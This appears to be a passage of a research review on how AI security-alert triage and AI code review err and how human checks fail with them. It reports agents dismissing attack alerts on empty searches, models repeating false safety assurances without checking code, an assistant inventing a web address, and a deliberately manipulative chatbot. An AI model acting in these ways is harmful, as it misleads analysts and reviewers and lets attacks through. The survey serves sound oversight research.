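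An AI can also close an alert without gathering much evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could search the logs before deciding. They used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and were tested with five ways of organising the investigation. With each one, they dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

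When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But the agent may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour, so an empty result doesn't rule out an attack. Four of the methods also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissal ends the investigation.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. A separate agent also challenges each proposed decision, so the stricter rule may explain only part of the improvement. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and quieter attacks may be harder to catch.

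### Why teams automate anyway

The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large security operations centre were linked to real attacks. At that rate, analysts would examine about 10,000 alerts for each one linked to an attack. If each alert took ten minutes, that would be roughly a year's work for one person.

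Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts skim by severity score or write blanket rules that suppress whole types of alert. Those habits also leave alerts unchecked, so careful human review of every alert isn't a realistic alternative to AI.

If the company in the example has time to investigate only 1,000 alerts, a random selection would include two of the 20 attacks on average, while the AI's selection includes 16. The company is much better off with the AI, provided it doesn't assume that those 16 are the only attacks.

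### Random audits and planted attacks

The obvious remedy is to check a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose the company audits 300 of the 9,000. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the four missed attacks is

1 − (1 − 300/9,000)⁴ ≈ 13%

so the audit will probably find nothing. For a 95% chance of including one, the company would have to check about 4,700 alerts, more than half of the pile.

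An audit that finds no missed attacks is also weak reassurance. If 1% of all closed alerts were attacks, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 1%, or 90 missed attacks among the 9,000 closed alerts. At that rate, the AI would have closed 85% of all the attacks, since analysts found only 16.

Planted attacks solve this problem because the team already knows the right answer. For example, a tester could log in to a staff account from abroad, set it to forward its mail to an outside address, and see whether the AI closes the alert. If the AI closes a fifth of such alerts, ten tests have an 89% chance of exposing at least one miss. Fifty tests would give a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the AI closed ten of the fifty alerts, its true miss rate for that kind of attack would probably be between 11%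 and 33%.

But planted attacks test only for the methods the team thought to try. A random audit can reveal something nobody expected, and also shows how the AI handles the company's ordinary activity. A team therefore needs both, and should add the corrected labels to the training data.

Across the five methods Tsegai and colleagues tested, about 18% of the alerts that agents closed after finding no records were attacks, compared with about 9% of those closed after finding some. An audit could concentrate on alerts closed with little evidence, as long as it also checks a random sample of the others to catch different kinds of mistakes.

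### What a wrong label does to analysts

Auditors also have to recognise an attack, and an AI's label can make them less likely to do so. The best evidence is Bono's randomised trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). Such trials are rare. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from working centres. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people detected phishing emails or intrusions first alone and then with a language model, so it is hard to separate the AI's help from the effect of practice.

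In Bono's trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI tool's verdict on each email and could open its explanation, while a control group worked without AI. Bono altered some verdicts so that each set of emails contained one malicious email labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email labelled "malicious". Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the tool.

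| Email and AI verdict | Analysts wrong when shown the verdict | Analysts wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labelled correctly | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, labelled correctly | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, labelled "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, labelled "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

Analysts missed nearly three times as many attacks when given a false "not malicious" label. A false "malicious" label made no detectable difference, but each analyst saw only one such label, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Part of this asymmetry was reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that "not malicious" labels were right 95% of the time and "malicious" labels only 80%.

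The label may not explain the whole increase in misses. The analysts who saw verdicts also got the emails the AI considered malicious first, so the mislabelled attack came later, among a long run of mostly harmless emails. A third group had the same order without any mention of AI, but Bono compared the miss rates only with those of the control group. Bono also didn't report what analysts thought before they saw a verdict, so the result is evidence of automation bias, not confirmation bias.

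Bono concludes that analysts gain little by checking emails that the AI considers harmless, since they mostly agree with it. The product already closes those emails automatically. But analysts who saw the false label still caught 54% of the attacks, and automatic closing would catch none of them. Suppose the AI labels 100 emails "not malicious" and five are in fact malicious. At the trial's error rates, the three policies would produce roughly these results:

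| Policy | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Close all 100 automatically | 5 | 0 |
| Analysts check them and see the label | 2 | 13 |
| Analysts check them without the label | 1 | 33 |

Whether preventing three or four misses justifies reading 100 emails depends on how busy the team is and how much damage an attack could do. In the trial, automatic closing let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the AI made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions.

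Bono's further claim, that these gains did not reduce protection, is less certain. Assuming the AI caught 80% of malicious emails, analysts working with it found 70% of them, compared with 79% for the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss.

The same error rates affect the audit of 300 closed alerts. If auditors miss 17% of the attacks they examine, the chance of detecting at least one of the four attacks falls from 13% to 11%. If they see the AI's label and miss 46%, it falls to 7%.

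### What analysts use language models for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) concludes that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and kept the decision for themselves. The study covered 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a security company sent to the model between May 2023 and March 2024. Most queries asked it to interpret technical data or improve a piece of writing, and about 31% involved understanding a command. Conversations usually lasted one to three turns.

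An analyst's decision can depend on the model even if the analyst only asks it what a command does. If the model describes the command as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert for that reason. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the model had no access to the company's systems, so it couldn't check who had run a command or why. The study examined what analysts asked, not whether their decisions were right. The participants were volunteers, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries.

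Discussions on Reddit suggest similar caution. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from security forums there, dated December 2022 to September 2025. Posters mostly described using language models for support on lower-risk tasks, and rarely letting them act alone. The researchers couldn't verify who wrote the posts.

In a newer study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that did most of the work of investigating alerts at a university's security operations centre. It searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted the report that an analyst would file when closing the alert. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

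Analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. Of the 36 verdicts they changed, they made 34 less serious and two more serious. They kept all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts.

The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign, often with good reason. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a service is suspicious in many companies but ordinary on a network full of students, and the assistant lacked that context. But nobody independently checked which verdicts were right, so the study can't show whether analysts were using useful local knowledge or habitually choosing the harmless explanation.

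For 26 alerts, analysts deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Those reports will present a firm conclusion to anyone who reads them and to any AI trained on them.

Analysts hardly used the assistant until Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it on 48% of the centre's alerts. The screenshots let them confirm a result without repeating the search, but couldn't show them searches the assistant should have made and didn't.

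The three main users estimated that the assistant, called the Companion, saved them 30% to 50% of their time. Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern about excessive trust, partly because an analyst caught the assistant inventing a web address. That catch is some evidence of vigilance, but the study would have no record of invented details that nobody noticed. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion".

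### From false alarms to missed attacks

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and security chiefs, all of whom had used language models. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Earlier research on security operations centres had found that false alarms were a major complaint, but as these participants handed more work to AI, they worried more about attacks that a trusted model might miss.

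That security chief's company, which has more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to triage alerts about one account logging in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. The analyst's 3 a.m. login could have triggered such an alert. Other participants wanted people to make these decisions, but many felt they had little choice about adopting AI because of competition.

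Almost all the participants rated overreliance as the most serious of five risks that the researchers presented. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision. One manager said that when a tool works well, someone might skip a check, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody formally assigned to it. The researchers' choice of risks may have drawn attention to overreliance, but participants had also raised their own concerns earlier in the interviews.

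| Proposed safeguard | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| A person checks the output before it takes effect | Common practice, though a few admitted that they don't always check |
| The model consults the organisation's own records | Nearly everyone suggested it, and one person used it |
| Further training on security data | Suggested, but nobody had done it |
| A second model checks the first | Mostly an idea for the future |
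| The model gives reasons and sources | Many wanted this, but some warned that wrong answers can also be persuasive |
| The model errs towards false alarms | A majority favoured this |
| Rules on AI use | Some organisations had them, but staff at one got around them |

The most common safeguard can't help with an alert that the AI closes before anyone sees it. Setting the AI to leave doubtful alerts open would help, but it would also lengthen the queue, so a team has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

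### What should a confidence score mean?

A confidence score could help with that decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula based on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack. Closing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed attack, and investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Investigation is therefore the cheaper choice when

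p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9%. An alert marked "90% likely to be harmless" has a 10% chance of being an attack, so it should go to an analyst even though the label sounds reassuring. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Closing a typical alert from the pile of 9,000 would still be reasonable, because only 0.04% of them were attacks.

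The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of alerts with a score of 10% are attacks. If nobody reviews closed alerts, a team can't check calibration from its ordinary records, because those alerts will all appear harmless. The team needs audits and planted attacks here too.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their approach only in a simulation. They assumed that analysts shown a raw score would escalate an alert only at 70% or above, and compared this with following the 9% threshold. The lower threshold naturally missed fewer attacks, but the simulation doesn't show how real analysts respond to a score. They also proposed a rule to escalate uncertain alerts, defined as those scoring between 45% and 55%, but the 9% threshold would already escalate all of these.

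How a score is presented may also matter. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to judge 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Accuracy was 65% with only a confidence display, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with an explanation of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional written reason. The difference between the top two displays could be due to chance.

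Each person judged only four alerts with each display, and nobody worked without a display, so the study can't show whether a confidence score alone is worse than none. Rajhans also didn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, which is needed to measure overreliance. Results in a working centre may be less encouraging. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of a deployed tool that explained its AI's output, and their accuracy did not improve.

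## Do AI reviewers show the same bias?

Language models that review code tend to accept what people and other tools tell them about it, especially assurances that it is safe. In puzzles, they also favour tests that fit their own guesses. Some of the experiments behind these findings used real security flaws, but none involved human reviewers.

Teams often use an AI reviewer as a second opinion, which is only useful if the AI reaches its own conclusion. Suppose a programmer wrongly believes that a change is safe because line 12 checks the input, and says so in a note. If the AI accepts the note and reports that the code is safe, a colleague who reads both may think that two reviewers independently agree, when the AI has only repeated the programmer's mistake.

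### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran the most direct test. They took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from real software, each consisting of a function with a known security flaw and the same function after its developers had fixed it. A good reviewer should call the first vulnerable and the second safe. They collected 16,572 verdicts using eleven configurations of models from four Chinese companies.

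Most of the verdicts came with notes from a static analyser that Liu and Gao had written. For each risky operation, the notes listed which checks protected it and which were missing. The researchers then falsified some of the notes. A false assurance listed a missing check as present in a flawed function. One identified line 12 as the check, but that line only ended the function with an error code. A false alarm listed a check as missing from a repaired function that had it. A model could detect either kind of false note by reading the code.

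The researchers compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so any difference in the verdicts should come from the falsehood rather than the presence of notes. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of 83 flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances.

False alarms did not do the same damage. Of 67 repaired functions, the same model cleared 67% when the notes were true and 79% when the notes wrongly listed a check as missing. The false alarm seems to have led the model to the right line, where it found the check. Seeing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

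Accuracy can hide how far a model defers to the notes. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will look immune to false alarms, because they can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses flawed functions and the second uses repaired ones. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. The researchers developed this measure on four configurations, then tested it on seven new models. On average, false assurances moved the new models 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". A averaged 0.16, with an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.24, and was positive for six of the seven models. The exception,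 Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

Four of the seven new models recognised significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, with losses of 13 to 19 points. No false alarm significantly reduced accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Liu and Gao fixed their prediction before running the new models but published the plan only afterwards.

### Why do assurances escape checking?

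The models' written answers suggest that they often didn't check the notes against the code. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers, usually after quoting the check that was supposedly missing. It disputed only 28% of false assurances. More often, it repeated the assurance as fact and moved on to other code.

Another possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to disprove. A model can refute an alarm by finding one check, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that no such check exists. Liu and Gao tested this by giving deepseek-chat the same claims in a separate request, where its only task was to compare them with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly rejected just 2% of the true assurances.

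A difference in difficulty may still explain part of the gap. The model caught every false alarm in 48 of 57 repaired functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the 57 matching flawed functions. The test covered only one model.

In the same test, the model also rejected 45% of the true warnings about missing checks. A missing check isn't always a security flaw, but a team that uses a model to dismiss a static analyser's warnings could lose many correct ones.

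Accepting an assurance without reading the cited line resembles the weak form of automation bias. It isn't evidence of confirmation bias, because the claims came from the notes rather than from the model's own earlier conclusions.

### Checking claims in a separate step

Liu and Gao tried eight ways to make deepseek-chat less susceptible to false assurances. For seven of them, the table shows the increase in the share of flawed functions that the model detected despite such assurances.

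| Change to the notes or the task | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | 18 at first, 8 on new functions |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | 11 |
| Print the cited line of code beside the note | None |
| Remove all the assurances | None |
| Ask for a verdict without notes, then show them | 5 |
| Check each claim in a separate call and hide the refuted ones | 6 |
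| Check each claim in a separate call and list the refuted ones as wrong | 13 at first, 12 on new functions |

Instructions did not reliably help. Liu and Gao picked rewording the assurances as the best of four options, but they measured its benefit on the same 83 functions they had used to choose it. On 66 new functions, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The gain from telling the model to quote the code was also uncertain.

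The model didn't use the contradiction between the note and the line it cited, even when the two were printed side by side. True assurances were useful, however. When the assurances were removed, the model recognised 10 points fewer of the flawed functions whose notes were true.

After the failed replication, the researchers compared the remaining remedies on a separate set of functions and tested the best one once, on 300 unseen pairs. This remedy checks each claim in a separate call, then lists the refuted claims in the review request. It raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%, and accuracy did not fall when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

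The remedy's 12-point gain is larger than the loss from false assurances, since deepseek-chat did only about 6 points worse on these functions with false assurances than with true notes. The remedy probably gave the model a useful hint as well as making it less likely to accept false assurances, because a list of refuted assurances identifies the missing check, which is often the flaw itself. The remedy also doubles the number of model calls, although the checking calls are short.

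### More willing to flag code, or better at judging it?

An AI reviewer can find more flaws simply by calling more code vulnerable. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) distinguished this tendency to flag code from the ability to tell whether code is flawed. They gave eight models the same functions with different statements attached. Some statements described the code's author as a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. Others changed the stated purpose or stakes of the review, or said an earlier automated scan had marked the code safe or vulnerable.

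The statements changed the verdicts of all eight models. The researchers measured the gap between detection rates after reassuring and alarming statements, as a share of each model's rate with a neutral prompt. The gap averaged 33% for statements about purpose or stakes, 24% for those about earlier scan results and 18% for those about the author. Most models found more flaws after an alarming statement, but some found fewer. GPT-5.2, for example, flagged fewer flawed functions when the prompt said that a scan had marked them vulnerable.

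When the models flagged more of the flawed functions, they did not get better at telling them from repaired ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed functions and 32 points more of the repaired ones when the reported scan result was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe". Across all the models and statements, correct and false alarms rose and fell almost equally. Half of the functions were flawed, and so were about half of those the models flagged, so a flag was little better than chance at identifying a flawed function.

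Models also flagged flawed code for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" on nine flawed functions when the prompt credited them to the senior engineer, but it correctly identified the flaw in only two of them. The researchers limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

Shifting both rates together can be rational, because a scan result is normally evidence about the code, and a sensible reviewer should be more willing to flag code that a scanner has already flagged. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a model that used the warning to look more closely would find nothing wrong with repaired code, and so wouldn't flag more of it. This objection is fair if the model can judge the code well, but these models could barely tell the two versions apart, so they had little evidence besides the warning.

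Either way, the AI's verdict partly repeats the scan result, so a reviewer should not count the two as separate findings.

Liu and Gao found that verdicts moved more in one direction than the other, whereas a simple change in willingness would have moved them about equally in both. The kind of statement may explain the difference. "Marked safe" gives a model nothing specific to check, but "line 12 checks the input" does, and the models checked such specific claims more often when they warned of a problem. Liu and Gao also cite other studies which found that descriptions attached to a code change can sway AI reviewers.

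### Wason's puzzle for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues studied how models test their own guesses, which is closer to confirmation bias. They used a version of Wason's number puzzle with 16 hidden rules. In each of 45 rounds, a model stated its guess at the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted. The researchers count eleven models, but this includes three models twice, once with and once without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through the problem in writing before it answers. Each of the eleven played 80 games.

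The researchers used Wason's ratio of contradicting tests to confirming ones. All eleven models scored below 1, from 0.14 (one contradicting test for every seven confirming ones) to 0.72 (about five for every seven). Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In the "opposites" prompt, they told the model to pick a property of its last test and reverse it, for example by trying falling numbers after rising ones. In the "two rules" prompt, they asked it for two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. A set that fails the first rule is then an example of the second, so it no longer looks like a failure.

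| Prompt | Average success with reasoning (six models) | Average success without reasoning (five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 42% | 19% |
| Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Two rules | 57% | 13% |

The paper's summary gives an average rise from 42% to 56%, but these figures match the average for only the six models with reasoning. Across all eleven models, the average rose from about 32% to 39%.

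The two-rules prompt lowered the success rates of three models when they ran without reasoning. Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10%, Qwen3-14B from 23% to 13%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 21% to 20%, a difference of about one game. Perhaps the Qwen models could not keep track of two rules without working through them in writing. The opposites prompt did not lower any model's success rate.

Fewer confirming tests can't fully explain success. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33%, even though it tested its guesses less critically (its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14). It seems to have improved because it made better guesses.

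The researchers also trained models on answers produced with the opposites prompt, so that they would use the method without the prompt. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, then did better at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of problems on one competition test, compared with 33% before training. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no clear improvement.

Klayman and Ha's objection applies to models as well as people, since a test expected to confirm a guess can disprove it if the guess is too broad. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) therefore uses games designed so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. For example, a model might see a bat, a tarsier and a seabird and guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". It could discover the mistake by testing an insect, but not by testing more vertebrates.

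In these games, too, the models that ran more confirming tests usually did worse. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games, and 27% of its tests were confirming. For models without reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were confirming, and the best of these models solved 41%. But GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, solved only 12%.

GPT-5.2-Chat made confirming tests 20% of the time in games it solved and 50% in games it failed. This is consistent with confirming tests causing failure, but a model may also make them because it has no good hypotheses left. In nearly all of its failed games, GPT-5.2-Chat tried at least one rule about spelling or wording, such as the first letter of each name.

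### Do newer models differ?

Many of these models are now old. Jhaveri and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shahriar and colleagues used some newer ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which their makers have since replaced. Liu and Gao included several models from mid-2026, but none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and nine of their eleven configurations ran without reasoning.

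Newer models differ sharply in how much a user's wrong hypothesis affects them. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, such a hypothesis lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 40 points each, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The two GPT models became much less likely to find the documents that would have corrected them. GLM-5 lost 21 points even though it found those documents as often as it did without the hypothesis.

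A model that resists one kind of suggestion may still be influenced by another. In that experiment, Sonnet 4.6 withstood a user's wrong hypothesis, but it changed many of its verdicts on code when Shahriar and colleagues gave it a scan result. The search task used short documents about invented facts, so a model could settle the question by opening the right one. Reviewing code often requires more judgement, so outside opinions may have more effect. A team can test its own AI reviewer by having it review code with a known flaw twice, once with a false assurance that the code is safe and once without.

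A model may recognise contrary evidence and still fail to act on it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models a series of facts about invented objects and asked after each fact whether a conclusion still held. Nearly all the models responded more accurately to facts that supported their current answer than to facts that overturned it. Several correctly said that a new fact weakened the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. The models included GPT-5.1, which is no longer current.

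*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in debugging, where AI agents looking for faults in large systems rarely revised their first explanation. In one case, the bug report emphasised how a group of servers reached agreement, and agents often searched only the folder for that feature, although the faulty file was outside it. When debugging, there is often no quick way to test whether the suspected code is the real cause, so an agent may get no signal that it should look elsewhere.

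An AI assistant can be designed to challenge its own leading explanation. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes one that diagnoses electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults using Gemini 3.8 Flash. One component looks for observations that would weaken the current diagnosis. Removing it lowered the assistant's average score from 79 to 74 out of 100. When the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess from the user to ten cases, the full version still adopted it in two.

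## Does judging before seeing the AI's answer help?

People who have to think before they see an AI's answer are sometimes less likely to follow it when it is wrong. The benefit is partial, though, and some experiments found none. The evidence comes from studies involving members of the public, clinicians, forensic science and Google's engineers. None of these studies hid an AI's verdict from security analysts or code reviewers, so applying the findings to technical review takes some inference.

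A team can ask reviewers to make a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, hide that verdict altogether, keep a second reviewer from learning what a colleague concluded, or remove details irrelevant to the decision. These measures are meant to stop one reviewer's mistake from spreading to the next.

### How much does a second review add?

Suppose two reviewers, one of whom may be an AI, each miss a fraction p of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of r. The fraction that both miss is

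p² + r × p(1 − p)

The p² is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest is the extra overlap, which grows with r. For example, r is 0.5 if a reviewer copies the AI's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half. If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws, the results are:

| How the reviewer treats the AI's verdict | r | Flaws that both miss | Chance that the reviewer misses a flaw the AI missed |
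|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 0 | 4% | 20% |
| Copies it half the time | 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| Always copies it | 1 | 20% | 100% |

In the last row the human review adds nothing, even though the records show two approvals.

Hiding the AI's verdict removes only the overlap that comes from influence, so it won't usually bring r to zero. Two reviewers who never communicate will still miss some of the same flaws because those flaws are hard to spot. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed 17% of the mislabelled attacks without AI and 46% when they saw the false label. That gives a rough idea of how much overlap influence can add, though the order of the emails may explain some of the gap. If an AI missed 20% of all attacks, then at those rates the AI and the analyst would both miss about 3% of attacks without the label and 9% with it.

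The AI must also judge without seeing the reviewer's opinion, which it might repeat.

The formula counts a flaw as caught if either reviewer finds it, so it applies only if nobody later drops a correct finding. Acting on every finding also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound changes, 19% of sound changes will get at least one flag.

### Experiments that made people think first

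*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In each question, 199 participants recruited online saw a photo of a meal and had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

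The researchers compared three forcing designs. In the first, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately or worked without AI.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
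|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people were right more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but still far less often than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests they also rejected some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy slightly, from about 66% to 63%.

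The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them less on average, but those differences could be due to chance. The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

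Forcing also helped some people more than others. A stricter measure required participants to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. On this measure, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Other participants went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant improvement. Both groups got better at picking the ingredient to remove.

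Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. One possible reason is that extra thought may not help much when people have nothing to check. They can check a photo for rice or potatoes, but they cannot look up whether a patient will become violent. If so, forcing should work better for an analyst who can open the mailbox log than for one who has only a short description of the alert.

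Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without any warning, people followed 72% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. Requiring people to write a reply to the warning had no detectable benefit. They followed 63% of the recommendations, which did not differ significantly from either of the other results. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that some studies have found forcing can worsen automation bias.

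### Forcing questions after the AI's answer

Some forcing designs let people see the AI's work first, then question them about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 214 people on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. An AI had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and the researchers had put an error into three of the plans. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered their assigned questions, then rated the work again and gave written feedback.

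One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked to continue. The assumptions group overlooked the fewest errors and the what-if group overlooked the most. Only the difference between those two groups was significant, so neither kind of question was clearly better than no question. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful.

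In a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. The order of all four groups was reversed from the raw results, and the tasks with errors, which had been harder, appeared easier. The researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round in that analysis. If they did, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question over no question. Until someone resolves the conflict between the raw and adjusted results, the experiment is weak evidence for either design. It also doesn't test whether judging before seeing the AI's answer helps.

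*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticizes cognitive forcing more broadly. Even if a design withholds the AI's recommendation at first, the information it offers usually explains only that recommendation. Such a design may lead people to consider other options but gives them little help in judging those options.

### Giving facts without a verdict

An AI can also report what it found without recommending a decision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call medical help or the police in a mental health emergency. Without advice, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation,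 their choices stayed unbiased.

For the 3 a.m. login, an assistant could report the mail forwarding without the label "harmless". The analyst could then check the forwarding without having a verdict to copy. But the assistant's choice of facts could still mislead the analyst. And if the AI were more accurate than its users, flags that didn't change their decisions would waste good advice.

### Staged release in forensic science

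Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they know what the police suspect before they examine the evidence. Dror (2025) reports in *Biased and Biasing* that fingerprint experts learn about a suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time, although it has no bearing on whether two prints match. Expert examiners have reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when given different irrelevant details.

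A colleague's conclusion can have the same effect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes fingerprint examiners who had earlier judged two prints to match. When researchers led them to think the match was a known mistake, they tended to change their answer to "no match" or "cannot decide".

Dror argues that neither experience nor willpower protects people from this kind of bias, and that trying to suppress it can make it stronger. A procedure called linear sequential unmasking instead controls the order in which examiners receive information. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits how far examiners may change their first analysis and requires them to document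 any change.

An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. Examiners receive only information relevant to their task, and they see the information that is least likely to bias them, most objective and most relevant first, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*.

For the login alert, this would mean the analyst reads the login record and mailbox log, writes down a provisional judgement, then checks the employee's travel dates and finally sees the AI's label. A code reviewer would read the code before seeing any assurance from its author that line 12 checks the input, but would first need a short, neutral statement of what the change is for.

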